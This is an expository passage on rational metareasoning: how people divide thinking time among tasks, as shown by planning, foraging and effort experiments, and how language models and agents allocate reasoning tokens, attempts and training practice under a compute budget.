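Both of these 2026 agents learn how much to plan within one task at a time, so their results don't test how to choose which of several goals to think about. A direct test might have a single search program play Tetris and Snake at once, so that any frame of search used for one game couldn't be used for the other. The gate would have to compare gains in the two games, so the experimenter would first have to decide how many points in Tetris are worth one in Snake.

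## Experiments on people

People divide their thinking among very different goals without being told how much each goal is worth. Psychologists studying how well they do this can see what a person chooses and how long she takes, but not which computations she performed or how much effort they took. Psychologists have therefore used rational metareasoning mainly to infer from people's behavior the thinking that probably produced it.

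### Deriving a strategy and comparing it with behaviour

*Resource-rational analysis* explains how a mind works by asking what the best use of its limited resources would be. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe it as a cycle of five steps:

1. Describe a problem that the mind has to solve, and its ideal solution.
2. State which computations the mind could use, what each one costs, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
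3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the predictions of that strategy with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the description of the problem or of the mind's limits and start again, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

The method extends John Anderson's *rational analysis* of 1990, which derived behaviour from goals and surroundings and assumed as little as possible about the limits of the mind. In the third step, Lieder and Griffiths look for the strategy

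$$h^* = \arg\max_h \bigl\{ E[u(\text{result})] - E[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \bigr\}.$$

Strategy $h$ takes time $t_h$ and uses an amount $\rho$ of the person's mental resources, and $\lambda$ is the opportunity cost of using one unit of those resources for one unit of time. This $\lambda$ plays much the same role as the $\lambda$ used to divide an hour among goals.

The best strategy therefore depends on what else a person could be doing, as when the woman chose between a quick and a thorough comparison of the flats. A psychologist who saw her choose the quick one could not judge whether it was careless without knowing what else she had to think about.

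Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already given people good strategies for most decisions, and that a person usually just applies one of these rather than solving this equation. So an experiment in which people behave as the equation predicts doesn't necessarily show that they estimate the value of a computation (VOC).

### Making planning visible

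Even a short plan allows an enormous number of possible trains of thought, and the final choice gives very little evidence of which one a person followed. A team of psychologists therefore hid the information that people needed for planning and recorded the order in which they clicked to reveal it, treating each click as one computation. The team ran four experiments online, with most of the analyses fixed in advance.

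In the first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web. They made three moves per round, and each of the 16 places they could visit held −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, with equal probability. They could click on a place to reveal its points, but only if it was next to the start or to a place they had already revealed. After each click they had to wait three seconds. There were eight possible routes but over 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

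The team treated the clicks as steps in a metalevel decision process and calculated the best policy for different costs per click. Before the first click, every route is worth 0 on average. If the click shows +5 or +10, the player goes that way; otherwise she goes another way and still expects 0. The click therefore gains ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 10 = 3.75 points on average, so if each click costs more than that, she should move without clicking.

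People came fairly close to the best policy. They earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking would have. In 81.5% of their clicks they continued a route that looked at least as good as any other, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. The best policy also mostly explores the leading route, especially when clicks are expensive, because doing so is likely to lead to a decision soonest. Consistent with this, people who clicked less followed the leading route more closely.

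People were less good at knowing when to stop. Under the best policy, a player stops mainly when the leading route is far enough ahead of the next best. People took this lead into account, but it affected their decisions much less than it should have.

The team also compared the best policy with 48 simpler strategies, built from three ways of searching and four ways of cutting the search short. It fitted each model to part of a person's clicks and tested it on the rest. The best policy predicted the clicks better overall than any simpler strategy, but it was the best model for only 45 people, while a version of "explore the leading route" was best for 41 and some other model for 9. Since exploring the leading route is nearly optimal in this web, the first experiment could not show whether people had adapted to the task or always plan this way.

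The second experiment, with 298 people, separated these possibilities by moving the large rewards. Each group saw four separate routes of five places.

| Where the large gains and losses were | Best way to search |
|---|---|
| In the first place on each route | Look at the start of every route before going further |
| Anywhere | Explore the route that currently looks best |
| In the last place on each route | Follow one route to its end before starting another |

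Each group searched in roughly the way that suited its own web. The last group's web is the most relevant to goals that are slow to start. The first four places on a route each held only +1 or −1, and the fifth held +20 or −40. As with the allotment, people had to do several nearly worthless steps to reach the one that mattered. They did so, even after a small loss on the way. The myopic policy predicted their clicks badly throughout, and also scored badly. However, people had practised on these webs and saw their scores at once, which may have made them more far-sighted than they are about an allotment in March.

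In the third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest rewards lay at the ends of the routes, most people looked there first and worked backwards, as they should. When rewards were equally large everywhere, the order of clicks along a route hardly mattered, but people still preferred to work forwards. In 92.4% of their clicks, they had already revealed the preceding place on the route, compared with 75.5% under the best policy. This habit lost them very little. It may come from ordinary life, where people often cannot tell which situations they might reach until they have thought through the steps that lead there.

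The fourth experiment used a different task, in which people planned road trips and had to type a city's name to see the price of its hotel. The 93 people in the analysis again worked forwards nearly all the time. They broke this habit in 7.2% of searches, and were more likely to when doing so was more valuable. The best policy predicted behaviour better than the simpler strategies once the team added this habit to it. Without the habit, it predicted behaviour less well than a simple strategy of looking at nearby cities first.

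The best policy fit people's behaviour better than the other models in seven of the eight environments across the four experiments. The environments are all small and predictable, and the screen keeps showing everything the person has revealed. The results are good evidence that people adapt their planning to the problem, but weaker evidence about someone who has to keep two flats, a chess position and a planting plan in her head. They also don't explain how people adapt their planning, since the obvious candidate, looking one step ahead, fits so poorly.

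### Choosing a destination before the route

People do much worse on larger problems, partly because the number of possible computations grows fast. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) reduced that number by splitting planning into two stages. The program first chooses a destination, looking only at what the destinations are worth, and then plans a route to it. With ten destinations and 17 stops on the way to each, it chooses among about 27 computations instead of 170. In each stage it uses a version of Callaway and colleagues' learned estimate of the VOC.

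The task was to plan a series of flights, each of which made a profit or a loss. Each click revealed one flight's result for a fee of 1. The amounts varied more with each step, so plans differed mostly in where they ended. The program found a strategy: check destinations until one is good enough, then work backwards from it, dropping any route on which a large loss turns up. With five destinations, it earned 206 points per round after fees, about the same as a program that considered everything at once (204) and more than people earned (125).

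Choosing the destination first is a good shortcut only if destinations differ more than the routes to them. When Consul and colleagues made the destinations much more alike, the program that chose a destination first did about 10% worse than one that considered everything at once. They also tested a network in which every route to a destination passed through one airport that had a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,500. A program that kept to its chosen destination averaged −80, while one that could switch after finding the loss averaged +51.

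Consul and colleagues then tried to teach these strategies. In the first training experiment, they divided 168 people equally among four groups and later excluded seven who had hardly clicked. The first group watched ten demonstrations of the two-stage strategy on the same ten-destination task used in the test. The second watched demonstrations of a strategy for only two destinations, the most that the older method could handle. The third got feedback on its own clicks in a small three-step task, and the fourth just practised.

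The group that saw the two-stage strategy averaged 204 points per test round, against 177 for practice alone and 167 for feedback. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, was 0.30 against practice, 0.40 against feedback and 0.26 against the other demonstrations, so the benefits were real but fairly small. Neither of the older kinds of training was reliably better than practice. This comparison doesn't show that two-stage strategies are easier to learn, because only one group saw demonstrations on the full task.

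The second training experiment used the web with the risky airports, where each click cost 10 points. It included a closer comparison, between demonstrations with and without switching. These are the results for the 169 people in the analysis:

| Training | People | Average score | Lead of the first group (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with switching | 45 | −27 | |
| Demonstrations without switching | 39 | −94 | 0.72 |
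| Practice only | 42 | −103 | 0.51 |
| Feedback on a smaller task | 43 | −108 | 0.53 |

Someone who chose a route at random and never clicked could expect about −100, because a destination was worth 50 on average and the risky airport took away 150. The other three groups therefore gained almost nothing from their thinking. The trained group did much better, but still earned far less than the program could.

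The destinations in these experiments differ slightly from the woman's goals. The plane can reach only one, so choosing a destination rules out the others, and they compete for more than thinking time. She could still choose a flat in the same two stages. She would first compare what each flat would be worth to her, then work out the bus journey from the one she preferred and change her mind if it turned out to be impossible.

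Some goals may exist only because thinking is limited. Griffiths (2020) points out in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that an agent with enough computing power could plan all the way to its final goal and would need no subgoals. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but a machine finds those moves in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using sequences that fit into a short booklet to reach intermediate goals such as finishing one side. On this view, many of a person's goals result from earlier decisions about how to save thought.

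### When to leave one task for another

Psychologists have borrowed their main theory of switching from biology. In 1976 Eric Charnov asked how long an animal should feed in one patch, such as a bush, before moving to the next. Let $g(t)$ be the food it has gained after time $t$ in a patch, with diminishing returns, and let $\tau$ be the travel time between patches. Its long-run rate of gain is

$$R = \frac{g(t)}{t + \tau},$$

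and this is highest when

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+\tau} = R.$$

This is the *marginal value theorem*: leave when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate, travel included.

Suppose the woman is doing word puzzles, and finds 8 words in her first minute on a puzzle, then 6, 4 and 2 in the next three minutes. Getting out a new puzzle takes a minute. If she leaves each puzzle after one minute, she averages 4 words a minute. If she leaves after two, she averages 14/3 = 4.67, and after three, 18/4 = 4.5. Two minutes is best, because she would find only 4 words in the third, which is less than her average. If getting out a new puzzle took four minutes, her average would be lower and she should stay for three.

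Now suppose that every other puzzle is poorer, yielding only 5, 3, 2 and 1 words in successive minutes. If getting out each puzzle takes a minute, she does best to spend three minutes on each rich one and one minute on each poor one, finding 23 words every six minutes, or 3.83 a minute. She can decide when to leave a puzzle by comparing what the next minute would yield with this average rate, which serves as the opportunity cost of her time. She doesn't need to think about any particular puzzle she might do instead. This works only if there are always more puzzles. With just two tasks and a fixed session, she should instead equalise their marginal returns.

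Payne, Duggan and Neth (2007), in *Discretionary Task Interleaving*, tested people in that second situation. Participants divided their time between two sets of letters and made as many words as they could from each. They switched often, and were right to spend more time on the set that allowed more words. But after finding their last word in a set, they stayed longer in the poorer set than in the richer one. A long wait without a word suggests that the rate of gain is low, so people seem to have let the rate fall lower in the poorer set than in the richer one before leaving. The same pattern appeared in two experiments with Scrabble letters and one with word-search puzzles.

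People also took surprisingly little account of the alternative. According to *Discretionary task interleaving*, how easy the other task was had little effect on when they switched, and neither did being told how much each task could yield. It may seem odd that they could favour the better task without comparing the two, but a very simple rule has this effect. Suppose a person leaves whenever she has gone 20 seconds without finding a word. If words come at random at an average rate of $r$, and $g$ is the time she will wait, her average visit lasts

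$$\frac{e^{rg} - 1}{r}.$$

That is 64 seconds at six words a minute and 34 seconds at three. She therefore spends about 65% of her time on the richer task, although she never thinks about one task while doing the other. The rule takes almost no computation, but it cannot adjust for a third task that is better than both.

People may use similar rules for very different kinds of search. Wilke and colleagues (2009) had people look for words in sets of letters, and compared them with people in an earlier experiment who decided when to leave one fishing pond for another. The main cues for leaving were the same in both. In the fishing experiment, people left a pond sooner if the previous one had been productive. The theorem predicts this, since a good previous pond raises the average. They also tended to leave just after catching a fish, which the theorem doesn't predict. They learned to leave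 earlier as the experiment went on, which suggests that they had been staying too long.

Research on simple perceptual decisions supports the same conclusion. A person might watch moving dots and decide whether more are going left or right, earning points for each correct answer and starting the next round as soon as she responds. Lieder and Griffiths cite evidence that people in such experiments gather more information before answering than they should to earn the most points per second. They think too long about each decision and so make too few, whereas psychologists have often concluded that people think too little.

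People can get closer to the best division when the payoff is clear and feedback is frequent. In one pair of experiments, researchers had people do two tasks at the same time and changed how much one was worth relative to the other. People adjusted how long they stayed on each task before switching, and earned nearly the maximum in each condition. They learned this within two or three minutes and kept to the same pattern until the payoffs changed. When people were making words, telling them what a task could yield made little difference, so experiencing the payoffs may matter more than being told about them.

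Students face the same problem when they divide an evening among items they have not yet learned. Janet Metcalfe and Nate Kornell proposed that people leave out what they think they know, begin with the easiest of the remaining items, and give up on an item when they feel they are no longer learning. Starting with the easy items makes sense if each item earns the same mark and time is short. But a student who stays with an item until she stops learning stays too long if she could still make progress on another. In the word puzzle with gains of 8, 6, 4 and 2, a person who stayed until she found nothing more would spend at least four minutes on it instead of two.

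### What makes thinking feel like effort

These experiments measure time, but people can also think more or less hard in the same number of minutes. In 2013 Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the brain chooses how much mental control to apply by its *expected value of control*. For a control signal $k$, which specifies what to concentrate on and how hard, in situation $s$, this is

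$$EVC(k, s) = \sum_i p(o_i \mid k, s)\,v(o_i) - \text{cost}(k),$$

where the $o_i$ are the possible outcomes and $v(o_i)$ is the value of each. They suggested that a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, carries out this calculation.

Suppose a person has a 60% chance of answering correctly with no special effort, 85% with moderate effort and 95% with great effort, and that the effort subtracts 0, 1 or 3 from the value of the outcome. If a correct answer is worth 10, the expected values after subtracting effort are 6, 7.5 and 6.5, so she should make a moderate effort. If it is worth 30, they are 18, 24.5 and 25.5, so she should make a great effort. But if she will get the same reward whatever she answers, she should make no special effort, however large the reward is.

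The theory therefore predicts that people respond both to the size of a reward and to whether their effort affects it. Romy Frömer and colleagues tested this in 2021 by telling people before each round how much they could win and whether it would depend on their performance. People performed better when the reward was larger and when it depended on their performance. This is good evidence for the general form of the theory, though many theories of motivation make the same prediction. To use the equation, a person would also have to know the probabilities in it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a 2018 model in which a person learns from experience which control signals are worth the effort.

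Neither version explains why control has a cost. Robert Kurzban and colleagues argued in 2013 that the feeling of effort signals an opportunity cost. A mind can use some of its processes for only one task at a time, and concentrating becomes unpleasant when those processes could be doing something more valuable. On this account, the same tax return should feel harder to work on with a phone on the desk. The account was a rival to the idea that effort uses up a store of mental fuel.

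Ross Otto and Nathaniel Daw tested the link between effort and opportunity cost in 2019 by varying how much reward people earned per unit of time. When the average rate was high, people answered faster and made more errors. This happened in tasks that required them to ignore distractions, judge what they saw, or switch between rules. Otto and Daw took this to mean that people were putting in less effort, which makes sense because people miss out on more reward with each extra moment they spend on a difficult question when the rate is high. But people could also have traded accuracy for speed without trying any less hard, so the result is clearer evidence about how people value time than about how effort feels.

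A more direct test of Kurzban's account would have to vary what else a person could be doing while keeping the task, its length and its reward the same. Otherwise, whenever someone found a task tiring, a defender of the account could say that she must have had a better use for her mind.

### Can the right costs justify any behaviour?

That problem affects the whole method. Suppose the woman's successive minutes on the flats would add 10, 6, 3 and 1. Stopping after two minutes is optimal if she values a minute of her time at between 3 and 6, and stopping after three is optimal if she values it at between 1 and 3. Every stopping time is optimal for some value of her time, so a psychologist who can choose that value afterwards will never find a mistake.

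Several critics have made this kind of objection. Lieder and Griffiths report that Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford see no principled way to decide what a person's limits are, and that existing models make widely different assumptions about them. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained that the approach predicts very little of how people decide. They gave failures of memory as an example, and Lieder and Griffiths replied that memory may have adapted to navigation and social life in the distant past, not to ten-digit numbers. That may be true, but it also lets the researcher choose which environment to assume, since behavior that is an error today could have been optimal in an earlier environment.

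Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that the method sometimes turns into a claim that people are resource-rational. A researcher who assumes optimality to infer a person's costs cannot then use the good fit as evidence that the person is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths agree that the method is separate from the claim. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and concede that researchers may tend to publish the cases where the method works.

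Their main answer is that researchers have to support the costs they assume with evidence, or test them. The woman's choices about chess show how a test could work. Her first minute on chess would add 8 and her second would add 7. If she stops after one minute, a minute must cost her between 7 and 8, but stopping after two minutes on the flats implied a cost between 3 and 6. No single cost fits both choices, so at least one of them must be a mistake. A researcher could treat both as correct only by giving each goal its own cost per minute, and would then need an independent reason for the difference.

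The experiments with the spider's web pass part of this test. The team fitted a separate cost per click to each person, so the number of clicks is weak evidence that people were behaving optimally. But adjusting that one number could not reproduce the order of people's clicks, or explain why they searched forwards in one web and backwards in another. The experiments don't show whether a person's cost stays the same from one task to the next, because each person took part in only one experiment and saw one kind of web. A stricter test would estimate a person's cost in one web and use it, unchanged, to predict how much they click in another.

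Consul and colleagues told people the fee for each click in advance, and people still earned much less than the program did. The effort of clicking, which the fee left out, could also have discouraged them, but it is unlikely to explain the gap in the web with the risky airports. Checking the airport there has a 10% chance of revealing the loss of 1,500, and switching to a similar route, which has an average loss of 150, then saves 1,350. The check is therefore worth about 135 points, and its fee is 10. Someone who skipped it to save effort would have to value the effort of one click at more than 125 points, even though she was willing to click elsewhere. Watching a few demonstrations also improved people's scores without changing the fee, so a better explanation is that they had not found the right strategy.

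### Goals that the experimenter supplies

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the goals. They decided that a word was worth a point or that a flight made a loss of 10, and participants accepted these values because they were paid to. The experiment with two sets of letters is the most like the woman's Sunday evening, but participants made words from both sets, so they didn't have to decide how much of one goal was worth giving up for another. They also knew how many tasks there were, and no new ones arrived.

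Aba Szollosi and Ben Newell raised a related objection to resource-rational analysis. They argued that a person, unlike a cash register with its fixed function, can invent her own problems and decide how to represent them. Lieder and Griffiths replied that once people have set themselves a problem, they may learn to solve it efficiently, and researchers can then analyse it like any other. This is a reasonable answer for the woman after she has taken up Portuguese, but it doesn't explain why she took it up, or whether something like her speed of learning influenced her.

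Researchers could ask people to bring their own goals to the laboratory and record how each person divided an hour among those goals. To tell whether another division would have been better, the researchers would also need to measure what each minute was worth to that person, on a single scale that covered all of the person's goals.

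## Language models and learning agents that allocate their own computation

Engineers who build language models can avoid most of that measurement problem. They can give a model thousands of test questions, count one point for each right answer, and record exactly how much computing each answer took. A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It often answers better if it first writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, but this takes more computing. Its designers therefore have to decide how long it should reason about one question and how to split a computing budget among many questions. If the model learns by practising, something also has to choose what it practises next.

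### How long to reason about one question

An early approach was to put the value of computation (VOC) into the model's training. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, score a chain of thought $z$ by how much it helps the model reach the correct answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\,l(z).$$

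Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives that answer, with or without the chain, $l(z)$ is the number of tokens in the chain, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per token. Suppose the probability is 0.2 without a chain and $\gamma$ is 0.01. A chain of 100 tokens that raises the probability to 0.8 scores ln 4 − 1 = 0.39. A chain of 50 tokens that raises it to 0.6 scores ln 3 − 0.5 = 0.60, so training favours the shorter chain.

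This reward differs from the VOC of earlier sections because it uses logarithms. Raising the probability of a right answer from 0.01 to 0.04 earns the same reward as raising it from 0.2 to 0.8, although it adds only 0.03 right answers on average instead of 0.6.

The model wrote four chains for each practice question. De Sabbata and colleagues kept the chains that scored above the average for that question, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process five times. The trained model never calculates the value of computation. It has learned to write longer or shorter chains, so its metareasoning takes no extra time when it answers a new question.

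They compared this method with giving the model worked examples and with STaR, which trains a model on any chain that led to a right answer, whatever its length. These are averages over tests of science, common sense, arithmetic and logic, with accuracy on a rescaled measure:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Worked examples | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
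| | VOC reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worked examples | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | VOC reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The accuracy gains over STaR are within the margin of error. The savings of 23% and 32% in tokens are not.

A model could save tokens by thinking less about every question. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that a model could answer without a chain of thought (easy) from those it could not (hard). The smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones with the VOC reward, and 34% fewer with STaR. For the larger model, the difference was 36% with both methods. The VOC reward thus taught the smaller model to adjust its effort more to the question, but mostly just made the larger model write less.

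A fixed price per token is also a crude measure of what thinking time is worth. Magnino, Marino and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robot Metareasoning*, do without one. Their robots plan while moving. A robot commits to its next $h$ actions and computes a new plan while it carries them out, so a longer commitment gives it more computing time but delays its reaction to surprises. If $Q(s, h)$ is the total reward it can expect from choosing $h$ in situation $s$, the value of the extra thinking is

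$$Q(s, h) - Q(s, 1).$$

Delay lowers this number only through changes in the world, such as a moving obstacle getting closer. The robot learns from experience to choose $h$ based on its situation, its current plan, and signs of how well its last search for a plan went. Over 300 navigation episodes, committing to five actions had the highest success rate of any fixed length, and committing to one had the highest total reward. The learned policy beat every fixed length on both measures. Muppidi and colleagues had found similar gains in Pac-Man and Tetris, but their agent, unlike these robots, needed a separate source of quick moves while it was planning.

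Both methods decide how long to think but leave the direction of thought to the model or planner. Oh and Gobet argue that a language model should assess a problem before reasoning about it, because a model that starts badly rarely recovers. They cite evidence that a bad start lowers accuracy by nearly 20%, but they have not tested their proposal.

### Splitting a budget among questions

A model can attempt the same question several times and get different answers. If it succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it solves the question at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1 - (1-p)^k$. One more attempt then adds

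$$p\,(1-p)^k.$$

This is a marginal return that falls with every attempt, so it is optimal to always give the next attempt to the question with the highest return. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out this rule and credits it to Damani and colleagues, whose *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) was an early study of how to divide a language model's computation among inputs.

Suppose a model has nine attempts for three questions, with success rates of 80%, 30% and 1%.

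| Attempts on the 80%, 30% and 1% questions | Questions solved on average |
|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 (equal division) | 1.68 |
| 1, 3, 5 (harder questions get more) | 1.51 |
| 2, 7, 0 (highest return next) | 1.88 |

The rule gives no attempts to the hardest question (1%) only because attempts are scarce. If more are available, the return from another attempt at either of the other two questions falls below 0.01 after thirteen attempts in total, and the next 17 all go to the hardest question.

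Many designers have assumed that harder questions should always get more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveys 221 papers on dividing a language model's computing and finds at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. One such rule gives each question enough attempts for a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. A question with a 30% chance of success per attempt gets nine attempts, while one with a 1% chance would need 299, so it gets as many as the cap allows.

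Bae tested this rule on stored answers from several models, with an average of 16 attempts per question, and gave the rule the true success rates. The ideal division in this table also uses the true rates.

| Test and model | Average success per attempt | Gain of the ideal division over equal division | Share of that gain the rule achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 points | 0% |
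| Programming, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 points | 2% |
| Mathematics, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 points | 13% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 points | 50% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 points | 74% |
| School arithmetic, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 points | 93% |

Giving more attempts to harder questions is therefore a good rule for a model that already solves most of its questions, but a model that fails most of them would waste attempts on questions it will almost certainly not solve.

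A program that can check its answers can stop working on a question as soon as it is solved. If it has no information that distinguishes the questions, it can do no better than attempt the unsolved ones in turn. For example, suppose it initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $k$ failed attempts at a question, its expected success rate on that question is $1/(k+2)$, so it should always attempt the unsolved question with the fewest failures. This is an index rule, with the expected success rate as the index, and it works because a failed attempt can only lower a question's index.

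To do better, the program needs information about the particular questions. Bae used a similar model's past success rates on the same questions. The program applied *Thompson sampling*, which randomly draws a possible success rate for each question from the program's probability distribution for that rate, then attempts the question with the highest draw. On the hardest set, this raised the share of questions solved from 14% to 27%. Two other rules did about as well with the same information. Without it, none of the three rules did appreciably better than taking turns.

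Bae then added noise to the information. The advantage of Thompson sampling disappeared when the correlation between the program's ranking of the questions and the true ranking fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. Substitutes that take little computation barely reached that level. Two strong language models that judged difficulty from the questions' text agreed closely with each other, but their judgments correlated with the weakest models' success rates at only 0.36 to 0.40. The gain also depended on the checker's accuracy. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers will accept a wrong answer to more than half of all hopeless questions within 16 attempts. In Bae's tests, such errors removed almost all of the advantage.

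On an easier set of questions, relying on a similar model's record made results worse. Taking turns among the questions solved 91% of them after 16 attempts per question, and Thompson sampling lost 4.2 points because it withheld attempts from the few hard questions that remained. Mixing the record with a belief that treated all the questions alike removed the loss. Most of this evidence comes from stored answers by models that are small by 2026 standards, so the gains may differ in size for stronger models.

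An apparent gain can also be due to chance. If a researcher uses the same attempts both to decide which problems get more computation and to score the result, lucky attempts will make the division look better than it is. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) examines this error in three neural-network solvers for combinatorial problems. It finds no detectable gain over equal division on problems like those a solver was trained on. Bae avoided the error by calibrating on one part of the data and testing on another.

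### Questions that need a minimum of thought

The model can also divide a budget of tokens, spending more on one question's chain than on another's. Returns then do not diminish from the start, because a chain that stops before it reaches an answer may be worthless. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, describe the utility of $t$ tokens on question $i$ as zero up to a threshold $\tau_i$, and after that as

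$$\phi_i(t) = \alpha\,(t - \tau_i)\,e^{-\beta(t - \tau_i)}.$$

Utility rises quickly past the threshold, then levels off and eventually falls. The CLEAR method searches for a single cutoff on marginal return per token, $\lambda$, at which the questions together use the whole budget. Each question gets tokens until its marginal return falls to $\lambda$, or gets none if even its best allocation would return less than $\lambda$ per token on average.

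With α = 1, β = 0.01 and tokens valued at 0.1 each, a question should get 78 tokens beyond its threshold and will then be worth 35.8. The program should attempt the question if its threshold is 200, because the 278 tokens used are worth only 27.8, but abandon it if its threshold is 300, because the 378 tokens needed are worth 37.8.

Wan and colleagues claim that there is always a price that exactly uses up the budget. But the number of tokens a question receives jumps from zero to hundreds as the price falls, and Conitzer and Sandholm's work on thresholds explains why there may be no single cutoff that gives the best division. One such jump matters little among the 500 questions in these tests, but it could matter a great deal when there are only three goals, as with the flats, the chess and the allotment.

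CLEAR uses the same α and β for every question, and a small text model predicts each threshold from the wording. These are the percentages of mathematics questions answered correctly by a 7-billion-parameter model, for two budgets in tokens per question:

| Mix of questions | Equal division, 256 | CLEAR, 256 | Equal division, 2,048 | CLEAR, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.0 | 14.6 | 21.6 | 22.8 |
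| Mostly easy | 9.0 | 33.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| Mostly hard | 1.0 | 6.2 | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Many easy and many hard | 4.4 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 27.6 |

CLEAR's gains are large when equal division cuts off most chains before they reach an answer, and almost disappear when tokens are plentiful. At 256 tokens on the balanced mix, giving each question tokens in proportion to its predicted length, without abandoning any, got 0.6% correct, even worse than equal division. A much simpler rule, which admits the questions with the shortest predicted solutions until the budget runs out, scored 14.2%. Nearly all of CLEAR's advantage at that budget therefore comes from abandoning questions with long predicted solutions, and very little from the exact price.

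If the same questions came back every day with the same small budget, CLEAR would leave the same ones unanswered every day. This starvation is correct if every right answer really is worth one point.

Deciding how to divide computation within each new batch of questions also takes some computation. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a program finds the best computation budgets for a set of training questions, then trains a small classifier to predict them. The classifier can immediately assign a budget to a new question, so most of the metareasoning happens before anyone uses the system.

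### Dividing practice among problems

In training, an attempt can be valuable even if nobody needs its answer. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times and learns from the difference between its successes and its failures. If all $N$ attempts succeed or all fail, it learns nothing from that problem. The probability of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N.$$

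With eight attempts, this is over 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but under 8% for one it solves 1% of the time.

*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this probability by $p(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on a problem. This factor approximates how much one round of training would raise the success rate. It is highest when $p$ is one third and zero for problems the model always or never solves. The method then divides a fixed number of attempts among the problems to maximise the sum of these products.

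The best problem to attempt next depends on how many attempts each has already had. By this formula, a third attempt is worth about 15 times as much on a problem with a 50% success rate as on one with 5%. By the ninth attempt, the easier problem has almost certainly produced a mixture already, and the attempt is worth three times as much on the harder one. Some hard problems received as many as 93 attempts, far too many to give to every problem.

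Compared with equal division, 20–40% more of the attempts contributed to learning, and scores on mathematics tests rose by 2 to 4 points on average. Li and colleagues estimate that equal division would need about twice as much computation to match these results. They tested models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so this estimate may not hold for much larger ones.

They object to dropping problems that the model never solves, since much of the purpose of training is to turn failures into successes. Their method can guarantee every problem a minimum number of attempts, such as two per round. At that minimum, a problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts would take about 50 rounds on average to produce its first success. The guarantee keeps any problem from being dropped permanently, but training may end before that first success.

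### A controller that chooses the next piece of work

An agent that works on one long problem for hundreds of steps also has to divide its effort. If it has a promising proof with one doubtful step, it could check that step, try to repair it, or start a different proof. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, assign these choices to a *controller* that is separate from the *workers* that do the tasks. Both consist of calls to the same language model, and every call counts against one budget. The controller repeats four stages:

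- *Assess*: it updates a short summary of what the work so far has established.
- *Propose*: it lists possible next pieces of work. It does not see the remaining budget at this stage, so that it will not leave out expensive ideas.
- *Evaluate*: it weighs the proposals against the remaining budget and chooses one.
- *Dispatch*: it gives the workers their instructions and the earlier results they need, or submits a finished answer.

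The third stage does the job of the VOC, but through the language model's judgment in words instead of a calculation.

Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a simpler one that had the same workers but chose each action in a single call that included the full history of the work. They allowed 100 calls per problem on 30 olympiad-style proofs, 120 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-2) and 507 problems that need long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini). They allowed 1,200 per problem on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild each of 200 programs from its documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read. The scores are percentages.

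| Model | Controller | Proofs | Grid puzzles | Long reasoning | Rebuilding programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Single call | 82.7 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| | Four stages | 91.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Single call | 93.3 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| | Four stages | 94.6 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | Single call | 78.0 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| | Four stages | 80.2 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

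The four-stage controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the consistent advantage across all 12 probably isn't. On ProgramBench, the controller also beat Codex by 13.5 points and Claude Code by 1.7 when using the same model as each of these commercial coding agents.

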